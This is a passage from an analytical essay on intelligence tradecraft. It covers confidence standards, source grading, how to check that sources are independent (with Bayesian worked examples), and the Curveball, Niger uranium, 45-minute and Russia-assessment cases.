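The university's paper, with information up to April 2019, reviews how the agencies had used confidence levels. The first version of Directive 203, in 2007, required analysts to state their confidence but didn't define it. Most agencies settled on high, moderate and low but disagreed on the criteria for each level. All of them looked mainly at the quality of the sources. Some also counted the assumptions in the argument, or considered how hard the question was and whether someone might be deceiving them. Senior readers complained of confusion, and in 2013 a deputy director of national intelligence told the writers of the president's daily articles to put likelihood and confidence in separate statements. The 2015 directive extended this rule to everyone, but agencies were still rewriting their guidance in December 2018.

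The paper gives no compliance rate, but it mentions what looks like a default to "moderate" in most products. This is similar to the officers who gave a B2 to about three-quarters of the reports they graded. An analyst who always chooses a safe grade near the middle will rarely have to defend it, but readers learn nothing from it.

Evidence on how consistently people can judge compliance is somewhat better. ODNI reviewers rate finished assessments against nine tradecraft standards, scoring most of the standards from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent). Two reviewers agree on the scores and a third checks them. The rating scale isn't public, but Tim van Gelder, whose research group tested it, describes it in a blog post. In one of the group's studies, individual reviewers agreed poorly, but agreement became reasonable when the researchers combined the scores of three. This suggests that ODNI was right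 to use three people, although its reviewers confer and those in the study did not.

Reviewers in that study also said the scale encouraged them to tick boxes. It is quicker to see that an assessment has a paragraph labelled "assumptions" than to work out which assumptions are missing. The scale leaves open whether reviewers should add up the scores. If they do, an assessment with terrible logic could still score well if its sources, charts and alternatives were in order.

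Only one of these studies comes close to testing whether compliance makes assessments better. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018), in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, used the standards to score reports on reasoning problems that had agreed criteria for a good solution. According to van Gelder, the scores broadly matched judgments the research group's own experts made by another method. This is encouraging, but the problems contained all the information needed to solve them, and nobody had to decide whether a source was lying, which is where the Iraq estimate went wrong.

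None of this research shows that assessments which follow Directive 203 more closely are right more often. To test this, reviewers who don't know the outcomes could score several hundred old assessments on how closely they follow the directive. Others would then check whether the high-scoring assessments were more accurate, and whether events called "likely" happened 55% to 80% of the time, the range Directive 203 gives for that word. Until someone publishes such a study, the best reason for these standards is that they let readers see how strong the evidence is, which the Curveball case shows can matter a great deal.

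### Curveball

Curveball was an Iraqi chemical engineer who sought asylum abroad and began talking to German intelligence around the start of 2000, though the WMD Commission's *Case Study* doesn't name the service. He claimed that Iraq had built biological weapons factories on trailers to hide them from inspectors, and that one had been working since 1997. He also claimed to have been present at a 1998 accident that killed 12 workers.

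The Germans questioned him and passed the results to the Defense HUMINT Service, the branch of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency that collects information from human sources. The service sent out almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. The Germans refused to let the Americans question him and said he wouldn't speak to them.

Nobody on the American side established that Curveball had worked where he said, what he wanted, or whether someone was controlling him. Defense HUMINT considered itself a mere "conduit" and thought that validation was the analysts' job. But as the WMD Commission pointed out, analysts can only check whether a story is consistent, technically plausible and credible for someone with the access the source claims, not whether he really has it. The CIA's own collectors routinely tried to verify access even for sources they couldn't meet.

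Meanwhile the language of the assessments became firmer. In December 2000 the agencies described the evidence fairly, writing that "credible reporting from a single source" suggested Iraq had produced biological agents, but that they could not confirm it. By October 2001 the CIA, also relying on Curveball, judged in a report that Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents. The October 2002 estimate concluded with "high confidence" that Iraq "has" biological weapons.

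The estimate attributed its claim about the mobile factories to "multiple sensitive sources". Curveball had supplied roughly 100 reports, and three other men had supplied one each. The Defense Intelligence Agency had already declared one of the three a fabricator, and another recanted in October 2003. An aide to the CIA's deputy director later told the commission that without Curveball the assessment had one other human source, "but not much more".

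Several people had doubts about him before the war:

| Date | Doubt | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | An American officer met Curveball for a medical check. He had a bad hangover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. | The officer told CIA colleagues informally. The analysts knew of his worry about drinking but kept their view. |
| Early 2001 | The Germans called him "out of control" and could not find him. | CIA weapons analysts saw the messages, but the CIA did not share them with other agencies. |
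| 2001 | Two foreign services noted that satellite images showed a wall across the trailers' supposed route. | Analysts set this aside and speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them. |
| April 2002 | Another foreign service said that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. | The same service believed much of his story and officially backed it. Analysts remained confident. |
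| Autumn 2002 | A German representative told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball had had a breakdown and might be a fabricator. | The chief says he told three offices but thought it "no big deal", because he assumed that there were other sources. |
| December 2002 | The chief's subordinate argued at a CIA meeting that nobody had properly vetted him. | A weapons analyst defended him and won. The aide's summary played down the doubts. |
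| January 2003 | The CIA's office in Germany warned that nobody could verify his information. | The deputy director, John McLaughlin, recalls asking the weapons analyst at about this time. She assured him it was credible. |
| 4 February 2003 | The division chief says he told the CIA's director, George Tenet, by telephone that the German reporting had problems. | Tenet denies that they discussed it. |

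The next day Colin Powell presented the claim about the mobile factories to the UN Security Council. He had spent days trying to remove doubtful material from his speech, but the commission found no evidence that anyone had told him about the doubts.

The division chief also says he warned McLaughlin in person shortly before the speech. McLaughlin doesn't remember this and says it is inconceivable that he would have let the material through after such a warning. The commission couldn't determine exactly who said what. It was confident that some version of the doubts had reached McLaughlin, but noted that the criticism became milder as people wrote it down and passed it up the hierarchy.

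The two sides at the December meeting were arguing about different scales of the Admiralty code. The division's officer questioned Curveball's reliability, which the letter grades, on the grounds that his story had improved over time, he had become less helpful once he had permission to stay in the country, and the supposed confirmation only showed that he had been to certain places. The weapons analyst replied that Curveball's reports were detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source, which would justify a better digit, the grade for the information's credibility. An engineer can invent a workable design, so her points did little to answer the doubts about his honesty.

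The estimate repeated the confusion when it called him a defector "deemed credible". According to the commission, the phrase apparently meant only that his designs were technically plausible, but an ordinary reader would have thought it meant that he was considered trustworthy.

### The grade he should have had

A fair grade can use only what the agencies knew when they issued the estimate in October 2002. This excludes the best evidence against Curveball, which investigators found in Iraq after the war. His office had dismissed him in 1995, the year he said its secret programme began, and travel records showed he was abroad during the supposed accident. The CIA finally questioned him about the wall in March 2004 and withdrew his reports that May, after he couldn't explain it.

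He should have received an F for reliability, because the Americans had no record of earlier reports from him that had proved true or false, and they had not checked his background. An E would have been too harsh in October 2002, when two foreign services still officially supported him.

A credibility grade of 3 seems right. Iraq had hidden a biological programme before, and contractors had confirmed that the design could work. But the satellite images contradicted his account of an important site, and three single reports of mixed quality were not enough for a 1. Some analysts would have argued for a 2.

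F3 is also the grade that the dockworker received, and this exposes a weakness of the code. The letter F covers a stranger about whom nobody knows anything as well as a man whose own handlers find him out of control. A descriptor would have had to make the difference clear:

> The source is one asylum seeker, whom no American has questioned about these claims. The service that handles him has had serious difficulty controlling him, and another service sees signs of fabrication. Satellite images contradict his description of one site.

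An analyst who had read this could still have thought the mobile factories probably existed, given Iraq's history. Under today's rules he could have written, in two sentences, "Iraq probably has mobile plants for making biological agents. Our confidence is low, because nearly all the detail comes from one man we have not been able to question." Powell might still have used the claim, but he would have known to ask about the source.

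## Checking that sources are independent of one another

The Admiralty code has no symbol for whether confirming sources are independent. An analyst could therefore rate the dockworker's story 1 (confirmed by other sources) because a newspaper had also reported it, even though he had sold the newspaper the story.

Two sources are independent when, given the truth, an error in one does not make the same error in the other more likely. Two honest people who look inside a warehouse will usually agree because they have seen the same thing, and that agreement is useful. They are dependent if they would also agree when they were wrong, for example because the same guard had lied to both.

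### What three reports are worth

The effect of dependence is easiest to calculate with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Suppose that before any reports arrive, the analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that the warehouse contains nerve agent. The odds are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25.

Each report then has a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of receiving that report if the claim is true, divided by the probability of receiving it if the claim is false. If the dockworker would report nerve agent 60% of the time when it was there and 20% of the time when it wasn't, the ratio is 3. For three reports, Bayes' rule gives:

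odds afterwards = odds before × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × ratio 3

This multiplication is valid only if the reports are conditionally independent. That means that, once we fix whether the claim is true, receiving one report doesn't change the probability of receiving another. For three such reports, each with a ratio of 3:

0.25 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 6.75, which is a probability of 6.75 / 7.75 = 87%

Now suppose that the second and third reports copy the first. Once the first exists, the copies will appear whether or not there is nerve agent in the warehouse, so each has a ratio of 1:

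0.25 × 3 × 1 × 1 = 0.75, which is a probability of 0.75 / 1.75 = 43%

The minister would see three matching documents either way. On the American scale, however, 87% is "very likely" and 43% is "unlikely".

The analyst often can't tell whether a report is a copy, because an allied service won't say where it got the story. Suppose there is an even chance that each later report is a copy. If it isn't, its source would report nerve agent with the same 60% and 20% probabilities as the dockworker. The ratio for each later report is then (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 1.33, and the three reports together give 57%. That is closer to the figure for copies than to the figure for independent reports, so an analyst who is unsure should not assume the reports are independent.

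These ratios are guesses, since nobody keeps statistics on how often dockworkers make false reports of nerve agent. A newspaper's copy of a report can add a little evidence if the newspaper checked the story before printing it. The calculation also covers only the reports that arrived. If ten other workers entered the warehouse and noticed nothing odd, that is evidence against the claim.

A more serious problem is that one deception can fool every source at once. Suppose that, if the drums hold only paint thinner, there is a 5% chance that the group has staged a deception that would convince everyone at the port. Then the probability that all the witnesses report nerve agent when there is none is at least 5%, however many witnesses there are. Their combined likelihood ratio can't exceed 1 / 0.05 = 20, so the odds of nerve agent can't exceed 5 to 1 and the probability can't exceed 83%. A chemical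 sample might raise that limit, because the group would find a sample harder to fake.

### Estimates that share their errors

Many assessments contain numbers instead of yes-or-no claims. Suppose five analysts each estimate how many litres of agent the warehouse holds, with a typical error (a standard deviation) of 100 litres. If their errors are independent, the average of the five estimates has a typical error of 100 / √5 ≈ 45 litres.

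If every pair of errors has the same correlation, r, the variance of the average of n estimates is the variance of one estimate multiplied by (1 + (n − 1)r) / n. For independent estimates that factor would be 1 / n. The correlated estimates are therefore worth this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five estimates with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.8) = 1.2 independent estimates. Their average has a typical error of 92 litres, hardly better than one analyst's figure. Adding more analysts barely helps, because the equivalent number of independent estimates can never exceed 1 / 0.8 = 1.25.

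The five figures will also look more accurate than they are. Because the analysts share most of their error, their estimates will typically lie only about 45 litres from the average of the five. A reader who assumed the estimates were independent would calculate that this average was accurate to about 20 litres. Forecasts of AI progress that draw on the same dataset can also agree closely because they share its errors.

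The formula assumes that all the estimates are equally accurate, that all the pairs are equally correlated, and that the estimates are right on average. If all five analysts rely on a table that overstates the size of the drums by a third, the formula won't reveal the error. Analysts can estimate r only from past errors, and for rare events they may have almost none. Both calculations are better for showing how much depends on independence than for producing a figure to give a minister.

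### Tracing reports to their origins

The analyst needs to find out how many origins a set of reports has. For each document, the analyst traces the claim back from source to source until reaching somebody who saw or measured something. The analyst then draws the sources as a graph, with an arrow from each source to whoever repeated it. If two branches lead back to the same person, document or sensor, the analyst merges them and counts them as one origin.

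The analyst should check independence separately for each part of the claim. Suppose a lorry driver tells a second officer that he delivered blue drums to the warehouse and that the guard told him they held nerve agent.

| Document | Immediate source | Who saw the drums | Who said what was in them |
|---|---|---|---|
| First officer's report | Dockworker | Dockworker | Guard |
| Allied service's report | First officer's report | Dockworker | Guard |
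| Newspaper story | Dockworker | Dockworker | Guard |
| Second officer's report | Lorry driver | Lorry driver | Guard |

The four documents contain two sightings of the drums but only one statement about their contents, from a guard whom nobody has questioned. The lorry driver's account makes it much more likely that the drums exist, but adds very little evidence that they hold nerve agent.

Two sources can share an error or bias even if neither got its information from the other. Two chemists will make the same mistake if they use the same faulty test kit, and two exiles from one political party may each exaggerate because both want a foreign government to intervene. After merging the branches, the analyst therefore has to compare the methods and motives behind those that remain. If two sources share a method or motive, the analyst should give the second less weight and look for a source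 who works differently or would rather the claim were false.

When a service won't disclose its source, an analyst can look for shared mistakes. Two accurate accounts may agree because both are true, but the same odd error in both suggests a common origin. Rangwala used al-Marashi's stray comma in this way. If the allied report repeats the interpreter's "poison" where the dockworker said "solvent", it probably derives from the analyst's own report. The absence of shared errors is weaker evidence of independence, since whoever rewrote the report may have corrected them. If the analyst can't trace the report any further, the accurate entry on the graph is "origin unknown".

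### Whether readers notice a shared source

Checking that sources are independent would be less necessary if readers discounted repetition on their own. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) tested whether they do. In the first experiment, 240 American adults read invented news articles about Japan's economy. One group read four optimistic articles, each citing a different expert, and one pessimistic article. A second group read the same mix, but all four optimistic articles cited the same expert. A third group read only one article on each side.

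Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that the economy would keep improving. Those who read four experts gave ratings 15 points higher than the group that read one article on each side, and those who read one expert four times gave ratings 13 points higher than that group. The 2-point difference could easily have arisen by chance. Participants could generally pick the cited experts out of a list, so they had not simply overlooked the names.

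The participants may have reasoned, sensibly, that an expert chosen independently by four journalists is unusually good. Yousif and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with student essays on a Swedish tax, whose supposed authors were in no position to check the claims, and got almost the same results. In another version, half the participants said beforehand that articles with different sources would be more believable. Even among them, the gap of about 6 points between four experts and one was not statistically significant. But only 79 people took part in that comparison, so they may have discounted the repeated expert a little.

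People did much better when the articles were about a bear on a school campus. Readers were 19 points less confident when all the reported sightings came from one student than when several students had seen the bear. The dockworker's drums are like the bear, since anyone in the warehouse could have seen them. A judgment that a country is rebuilding its weapons programme is more like the economic forecast, and its readers probably need more help.

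Later experiments have produced mixed results. According to *Getting to the source of the illusion of consensus* (2021), the effect arises when people are unsure whether the original sources are independent. In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, 78 American adults judged 60 real claims presented in mock social media posts, and most were not swayed by whether the people who agreed had used the same sources.

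The difference between citing one source repeatedly and citing several seems to become clearer with more repetition. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025) showed participants fictional posts about genetically modified crops. After one post on each side, participants saw nine more in favour, in three batches, from different news outlets. The first batch raised confidence whether the posts cited one expert or several. After that, confidence stayed level when the posts cited the same expert but kept rising when they cited different ones. A second experiment, with posts against the crops, found a similar pattern.

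The participants were mostly online volunteers, and none of these experiments tested intelligence analysts at work. But the results suggest that printing a source's name beside each report isn't enough. The assessment should state outright that four reports come from one person.

### Citations without evidence

Scientists cite their sources openly, so anyone can draw a graph of which papers cite which. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, did this for a claim about the muscle disease inclusion body myositis. The claim was that β amyloid, a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease, builds up in patients' muscle fibres and damages them. Many researchers treated this as likely or established. Greenberg found 242 papers that discussed the claim and 675 citations between them.

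Four of the ten most authoritative papers in the network had experimental data supporting the claim. All four came from the same research group, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. Six other papers had data that weakened or contradicted the claim. Three of these, from independent groups, covered 35 patients. Twenty-eight of the patients had no affected muscle fibres, and the other seven had five or fewer. Yet the four supportive papers received 94% of the citations to experimental data, and the six critical ones 6%.

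Greenberg found that 95% of the citation chains supporting the claim passed through four review papers by one research group. Three papers also stated that another group had confirmed the claim, although that group had found no β amyloid in three of its five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two. The idea that the build-up came early in the disease began as a suggestion, but later papers stated it as fact without new data.

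Greenberg simulated a network in which authors also cited the six critical papers. Five of them gained as much standing as the supportive papers, and he concluded that belief in the claim would have been balanced. He did not show that the claim was false. In the actual literature, a newcomer would have seen dozens of agreeing papers and had little reason to suspect that one group had produced most of the support.

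The original source of a claim may contain no evidence for it. In *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025) traced the citations for two figures, that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and takes 70% of the fresh water people withdraw. Only about 1.5% of the documents cited for these figures contained original data. Between 60% and 80% of the citation chains ended in a document that had no supporting data or didn't contain the figure at all. From the available data, Puy and colleagues estimated that the true shares could be anywhere between 18% and 50% for crops, and between 45% and 90% for water.

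About 30% of the documents in each network were endpoints, which made it seem that many people had checked the figures independently. An analyst who traces a report to its origin therefore has to open the original source and check whether it contains the claim. Researchers probably choose to map claims they already doubt, so these studies can't show how common the problem is.

### Uranium from Niger

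In the case of Iraq and Niger, governments kept much of the graph secret. The American estimate of October 2002 stated that Iraq was trying to buy uranium ore and yellowcake, a concentrated form of uranium, and that a foreign service had reported that Niger planned to send Iraq several tons. According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the statement about Niger rested mainly on three reports that one foreign service gave the CIA in late 2001 and early 2002. Press accounts widely identified the service as Italian, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium*. One of the reports claimed to give the "verbatim text" of an agreement signed in July 2000 for 500 tons.

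The reports were consistent with earlier information that Iraq's ambassador to the Vatican was arranging a visit to Niger in 1999. That supported them less than it might seem, because a forger who knew about the visit could have made up a contract to fit it.

After Vice President Dick Cheney asked for more information, the CIA sent a former ambassador, Joseph Wilson, to Niger in February 2002. A former prime minister told Wilson he knew of no uranium contract with any rogue state and would have known if there had been one. But he recalled meeting an Iraqi delegation in June 1999 to discuss "expanding commercial relations", which he took to mean uranium. He had let the matter drop because of the UN's sanctions. Wilson had found a separate source, who contradicted the reported contract but gave some support to the idea that Iraq was interested in buying uranium.

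On 9 October 2002, days after the estimate came out, an Italian journalist gave papers about the supposed sale to the American embassy in Rome. The State Department's intelligence bureau soon doubted that they were genuine. The CIA's weapons analysts did not obtain copies for several months, and during that time they kept answering policymakers' questions about the deal without mentioning those doubts.

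The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, recognised the papers as forgeries as soon as it reviewed them. The signatures were forged, the official titles were wrong, and the papers cited an out-of-date law. One referred to a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", though that date was a Friday. The CIA then concluded that its three original reports derived from the same forgeries and withdrew them in April 2003. In June it told its director that it no longer had enough other reporting to conclude that Iraq had sought uranium abroad.

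Other apparent support also led back to the forgeries. The French had also assessed that Iraq was trying to buy uranium from Niger, but the Americans learned in March 2003 that the French had initially relied on the same documents, according to a passage from the Senate committee's report quoted by Talking Points Memo, an American political news site. The US Department of Energy had rejected the main evidence for a revived nuclear programme, a purchase of aluminium tubes. It still agreed that Iraq was reviving the programme, partly because of the Niger reports, so its seemingly independent judgement rested in part on a forged contract.

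### The British judgment and its critics

The British government's September 2002 dossier made the more limited claim that Iraq had "sought" significant quantities of uranium from Africa, not that it had bought any. President George W. Bush attributed this claim to the British government in his January 2003 State of the Union address.

In 2004 an official inquiry under Lord Butler, a retired head of the civil service, found the intelligence credible. An extract from the inquiry's report in the Los Angeles Times' *‘Reports ... Were Seriously Flawed’* gives the reasons. All sides accepted that Iraqi officials had visited Niger in 1999, and Britain had intelligence "from several different sources" that they went to acquire uranium. Uranium made up almost three-quarters of Niger's exports. The British government did not have the forged papers when it assessed the intelligence. According to The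 Christian Science Monitor's *Some vindication of claims Iraq was uranium shopping*, Butler called both the British claim and Bush's sentence "well-founded".

Critics doubted that the sources were separate. The Intelligence and Security Committee had described them in 2003, in paragraphs that Talking Points Memo reproduces. Britain's Secret Intelligence Service (SIS) had two sources, one of which relied on documents, and another agency had intercepted communications about an Iraqi official's visit. Talking Points Memo argues that the document-based source was an Italian summary of the forged papers. If so, one of SIS's two sources depended on the forgeries, even though Britain did not hold them.

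The committee's paragraphs make this plausible but don't prove it. After SIS saw the forgeries, it went back to its first source to check the documents, and told the committee that its judgment of the second source had not changed. The committee found SIS's continued belief reasonable. But the paragraphs don't identify the first source's documents or explain how the second source knew what he reported.

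If the critics are right, Britain had one source left for the disputed point. The intercepts concerned a visit that nobody denied, but not necessarily its purpose. In the earlier example, two independent reports raise a 20% probability to 69%, while one raises it to only 43%. Losing a source this way weakens a claim without showing that it is false.

The Independent's *Butler 'wrong' on Iraq uranium link* reports that American investigators also thought the claim inherently unlikely because Iraq already had 550 tons of yellowcake. That is reasonable, although a government planning a secret weapons programme might not want to use a stock that inspectors knew about. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched Iraq after the invasion, found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa in the 1990s. A British minister told the House of Lords, in an answer published by the UK Parliament, that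 the government still believed there was credible evidence for the claim.

Because the documents were forged, the claim of a 500-ton contract has no support, but Iraqi officials may still have gone to Niger hoping to buy uranium. An outsider can't tell whether they did without knowing where the second British source got his information.

### The same source again

The forged contract reached Washington by several routes. A single report can also seem more credible when the same reader sees it several times. The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) listed "repetition of questionable data" among the reasons the President's Daily Briefs overstated the case against Iraq.

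Suppose a president thinks a claim is 20% likely to be true and receives a report with a likelihood ratio of 3. He should move to 43%. If he sees the same report on four more mornings and treats it as new evidence each time, his odds become 0.25 × 3⁵ ≈ 61, a probability of 98%. In experiments by Connor Desai and colleagues, people stopped gaining confidence when they kept seeing the same expert's name. A president reading a short article that names no source doesn't have that cue. The briefer could help by marking each item as new reporting or a repeat.

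Reports with different contents may still come from very few people, as nearly a hundred from Curveball did. Butler counted the human intelligence reports that had materially influenced British assessments of Iraqi deception and concealment. According to the Iraq Inquiry, a later official investigation of Britain's part in the war, he found that more than 80% came from two main sources, one of whom supplied two-thirds. The agencies considered both reliable at the time, but after the war SIS came to doubt the one who had supplied fewer reports.

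Butler also found that two sources had produced about two-thirds of all the intelligence reports circulated in 2002. One had reported accurately on some important issues, but on chemical and biological weapons he could only pass on what his contacts in Baghdad told him. The other was an established source who had begun to quote a new sub-source on the same weapons. An analyst who traced the weapons reports only to these two men, and not to the people who had given them the information, would have judged the reports reliable because of the men's record on other subjects.

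## Keeping assessments free of pressure and their caveats intact

An assessor needs a different kind of independence than a source does, namely freedom from people who want a particular answer. If the minister has already announced that she will close the port, and her chief of staff then asks the analyst to look again at whether the warehouse holds nerve agent, the analyst knows which answer would suit the minister.

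Pressure reduces the value of his answer much as copying reduces the value of a report. Without pressure, he would conclude "nerve agent" 80% of the time when one was present and 20% of the time when none was, a likelihood ratio of 4. His conclusion would then raise the probability of a nerve agent from 20% to 50%. Suppose instead there is an even chance that he says "nerve agent" regardless of the evidence because the minister wants that answer. The ratio falls to (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 1.5, and the same conclusion raises the probability from 20% to only 27%.

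If the analyst concludes that there is no nerve agent, the ratio is 0.25 with or without the pressure, because pressure would never have produced that answer. An unwelcome judgment therefore keeps its full value as evidence. This assumes that pressure pushes analysts only toward the answer the minister wants, but an analyst who resents the minister may exaggerate his doubts.

Pressure for a particular answer can also come from colleagues. At Britain's SIS, "Requirements" officers checked the reports that other officers collected from their agents. *A Critical Look at Britain's Spy Machinery* (Davies, 2005) describes how the service gradually weakened them. Requirements officers had their own directorate until 1979, but after the Cold War the service put them under the managers who ran the agents. A former senior officer told Davies that officers become loyal to their agents, which Requirements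 was supposed to correct for. Davies blames the long decline of Requirements for the service's poor checking of its Iraqi sources in 2002. His history makes that plausible, though nobody can show that a stronger Requirements staff would have caught the errors.

### What the safeguards do

Directive 203 prohibits analysts from shaping an assessment to support a particular audience, agenda or policy. The rule covers an analyst's own politics as well as a minister's, so both sides in a dispute can invoke it, as both have done in the recent American disputes.

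An analyst who thinks someone has broken the rule can go to an ombuds, an official who hears complaints in confidence. Under the directive, ODNI's Analytic Ombuds can advise analysts, arbitrate, recommend changes and open inquiries. Analysts at other agencies must try their own agency's procedures first, unless they believe those won't keep the complaint confidential. The ombuds holds no other post at ODNI but reports to one of the director's deputies, and the directive doesn't give the ombuds power to stop an assessment or reverse an edit. This arrangement looks weakest for complaints about the director's own staff.

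The CIA has its own ombudsman, who surveys employees every year. Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* (2026) quotes a report in The Atlantic that many more employees now worry about political influence than before President Trump returned to office. The survey is voluntary, its results are not public, and the number of respondents is unknown. Most respondents were satisfied with their immediate managers, according to Al Jazeera's Arabic summary of the same report, and the CIA says it remains committed to independent analysis. Such complaints predate this administration. In a 2015 survey at US Central Command, the military headquarters for the Middle East, more than 65% of respondents believed that their analysis had been suppressed or distorted, according to The Intercept (2024). But that figure covers conflicts with earlier analysis and editorial disagreements as well as politicisation,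 so it doesn't show how many respondents blamed politics.

An agency that disagrees with a joint assessment writes its own view into the text, and Directive 203 requires analysts to bring significant differences to readers' attention. Recording dissent protects minority views and makes it harder for a senior official to impose one answer quietly, but it only works if agencies take part. According to officials quoted in an article excerpted by Drudge Retort, the CIA stopped co-authoring assessments in 2025 with the National Intelligence Council, the ODNI body that writes joint assessments, and has since partly resumed. A CIA spokesperson said the agency "participates fully".

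Analysis of alternatives means setting out other plausible explanations and the signs that would favour each. In the dockworker's case, the analyst might write, "The drums may hold paint thinner. A delivery of protective suits would make nerve agent more likely." If the chief of staff later demands a firmer judgment, the analyst can ask whether anyone has seen the suits. Writing down the signs beforehand makes it harder to change the judgment for any other reason.

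The last safeguard is to let analysts approve the public version of their work, a right Directive 203 doesn't give them. Their approval would have to cover the foreword and the press release, where officials are most likely to drop a caveat, and the people approving the text would have to know the evidence. In 2002 the British government had its most senior intelligence committee approve a public dossier, but the dossier still left out the caveats.

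### The 45-minute claim

The government published its dossier on Iraq's weapons on 24 September 2002, four months before the largely plagiarised one. It drew on the work of the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), in which agency heads and senior officials agree Britain's joint assessments. The dossier's most famous claim came from a single SIS report issued at the end of August. In that report, an established source quoted a senior Iraqi officer as saying that chemical and biological munitions could be with military units and ready to fire within 45 minutes.

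The wording changed as the claim moved towards the public:

| Document | The claim |
|---|---|
| Secret JIC assessment, 9 September | Intelligence indicates that munitions could reach units from forward storage sites and be ready to fire within 45 minutes |
| Main text of the draft dossier, 16 September | Iraq's military "may be able" to deploy the weapons within 45 minutes |
| Main text of the published dossier | Iraq's military "are able" to do so |
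| Tony Blair's foreword | Iraq's military planning allows for some weapons of mass destruction to be ready within 45 minutes of an order |

The secret assessment presented the claim as something intelligence indicated, not as fact, and made clear that the munitions would come from storage sites near the troops. The public text dropped both points. Neither document explained what kind of munitions these were. John Scarlett, who chaired the JIC, later told Lord Hutton's inquiry into the death of the government weapons expert David Kelly that he had understood them to be battlefield shells or small-calibre weapons, not missiles. Readers of the dossier could not have known that, and The Sun ran a story about British bases in Cyprus under the headline "Brits 45 mins from doom". Blair himself told the House of Commons in 2004 that, when it voted for war, he had not known the claim referred only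 to battlefield weapons.

"May be able" became "are able" after Alastair Campbell, Blair's director of communications, pointed out to Scarlett that "may" was weaker than the dossier's summary. The two passages did disagree, but Scarlett should have weakened the summary instead, because only one report supported the claim.

Brian Jones, who led the chemical and biological weapons analysts at the Defence Intelligence Staff, put his reservations about the dossier in writing. His staff had suggested qualifying the 45-minute claim with "intelligence suggests" because the claim had a single source. Their managers overruled them, citing a new SIS report so secret that Jones's team could not see it.

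That report came from a "new source on trial", according to Lord Butler's inquiry, as quoted by Davies. It arrived too late for the assessment of 9 September but gave the dossier's drafters "significant assurance" that Iraq was producing chemical and biological agents. SIS withdrew it in July 2003 because the chain of sources had been discredited. After the war, the man who had supposedly supplied the information denied doing so.

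Butler concluded in 2004 that the JIC should not have used the 45-minute claim, in its assessment or in the dossier, without stating what it was believed to refer to. He found that the dossier's judgments went to the outer limits of the available intelligence but not beyond them, and that it had been wrong to keep the new report from Jones's experts. He also reported that post-war checks had cast doubt on one link in the chain behind the 45-minute report, and SIS withdrew the report later that year. He found no evidence that policy concerns had pulled the JIC's assessments in any direction. But according to Davies, Butler thought the government should not again publish intelligence under the committee's name to persuade the public.

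The Iraq Inquiry under Sir John Chilcot reported in 2016 that the government had presented its judgments about Iraq's weapons with unjustified certainty. It found no evidence that Blair's office had improperly influenced the text, but it thought the JIC should have made clear to Blair that the intelligence had not established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons.

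Two inquiries cleared the government of improper pressure over a dossier that had lost its caveats. Hutton came closer to explaining the loss when he wrote that Blair's wish for a strong dossier might have "subconsciously influenced" Scarlett and his colleagues. Scarlett was helping to make the dossier persuasive while also approving it as an accurate account of the intelligence. Approval from Jones, who had no part in making the government's case, would have been a better safeguard.

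The US WMD Commission asked the analysts who had worked on Iraq's weapons whether political pressure had changed their judgments, and all said it had not. The commission accepted this but added that they had worked in an environment that did not encourage scepticism. Analysts may not notice such an influence or want to admit to it. The commission was not authorised to examine how policymakers used the intelligence, so its finding doesn't clear the politicians who presented the claims to the public.

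### The assessment of Russian interference

In January 2017 the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) judged that Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, had tried to influence the 2016 American election. They also judged that he had aspired to help Donald Trump win, the CIA and FBI with high confidence and the NSA with moderate confidence.

The main dispute about sourcing concerns unverified reports on Trump by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer. He compiled them for a research firm hired by lawyers for the Democratic Party and Hillary Clinton's campaign. The agencies attached a summary of his material to the most secret version of the assessment.

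The Senate intelligence committee, then chaired by a Republican, endorsed the assessment in a bipartisan report in 2020. It found that the tradecraft was sound, that the analysts had faced no political pressure, and that the agencies had not used Steele's material in the body of the assessment or to support any of its judgments.

A CIA review that director John Ratcliffe declassified in July 2025 contradicted the last point. According to the review, the main text referred to Steele's material as part of the support for the judgment that Putin aspired to help Trump. The CIA's deputy director for analysis had warned that including the material in any form would endanger the whole paper's credibility, but John Brennan, then the CIA's director, insisted on including it. The review also criticised the rushed schedule, the unusually close involvement of agency heads, and the CIA and FBI's high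 confidence in the judgment about Putin's aim.

Officials drew far stronger conclusions. Ratcliffe accused Brennan of putting "narrative consistency" above "analytical soundness", according to The Blaze. Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, accused the Obama administration of a "treasonous conspiracy". But the review had called much of the tradecraft "robust and consistent", as a former intelligence officer points out in The Contrarian's *A Farewell Letter to Tulsi Gabbard*. The review also didn't directly contradict any earlier American intelligence, according to Lyngaas (2026), in *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards*.

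The committee and the review can both be partly right. The judgment may have had enough support without Steele's material, as the committee thought, but the reference to that material may still have made the judgment look better supported than it was. The review has the better argument about the use of the material, because a reference listed as support counts as support, whatever the drafters intended. That is a good reason to correct the assessment, and perhaps to lower the confidence in one judgment. It doesn't show that Russia didn't interfere in the election, or that anyone committed treason.

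### The memo on Venezuela

In March 2025 President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act to deport alleged members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. The act allows the government to remove citizens of a country that is at war with the United States or invading it, so it mattered legally whether Venezuela's government was directing the gang.

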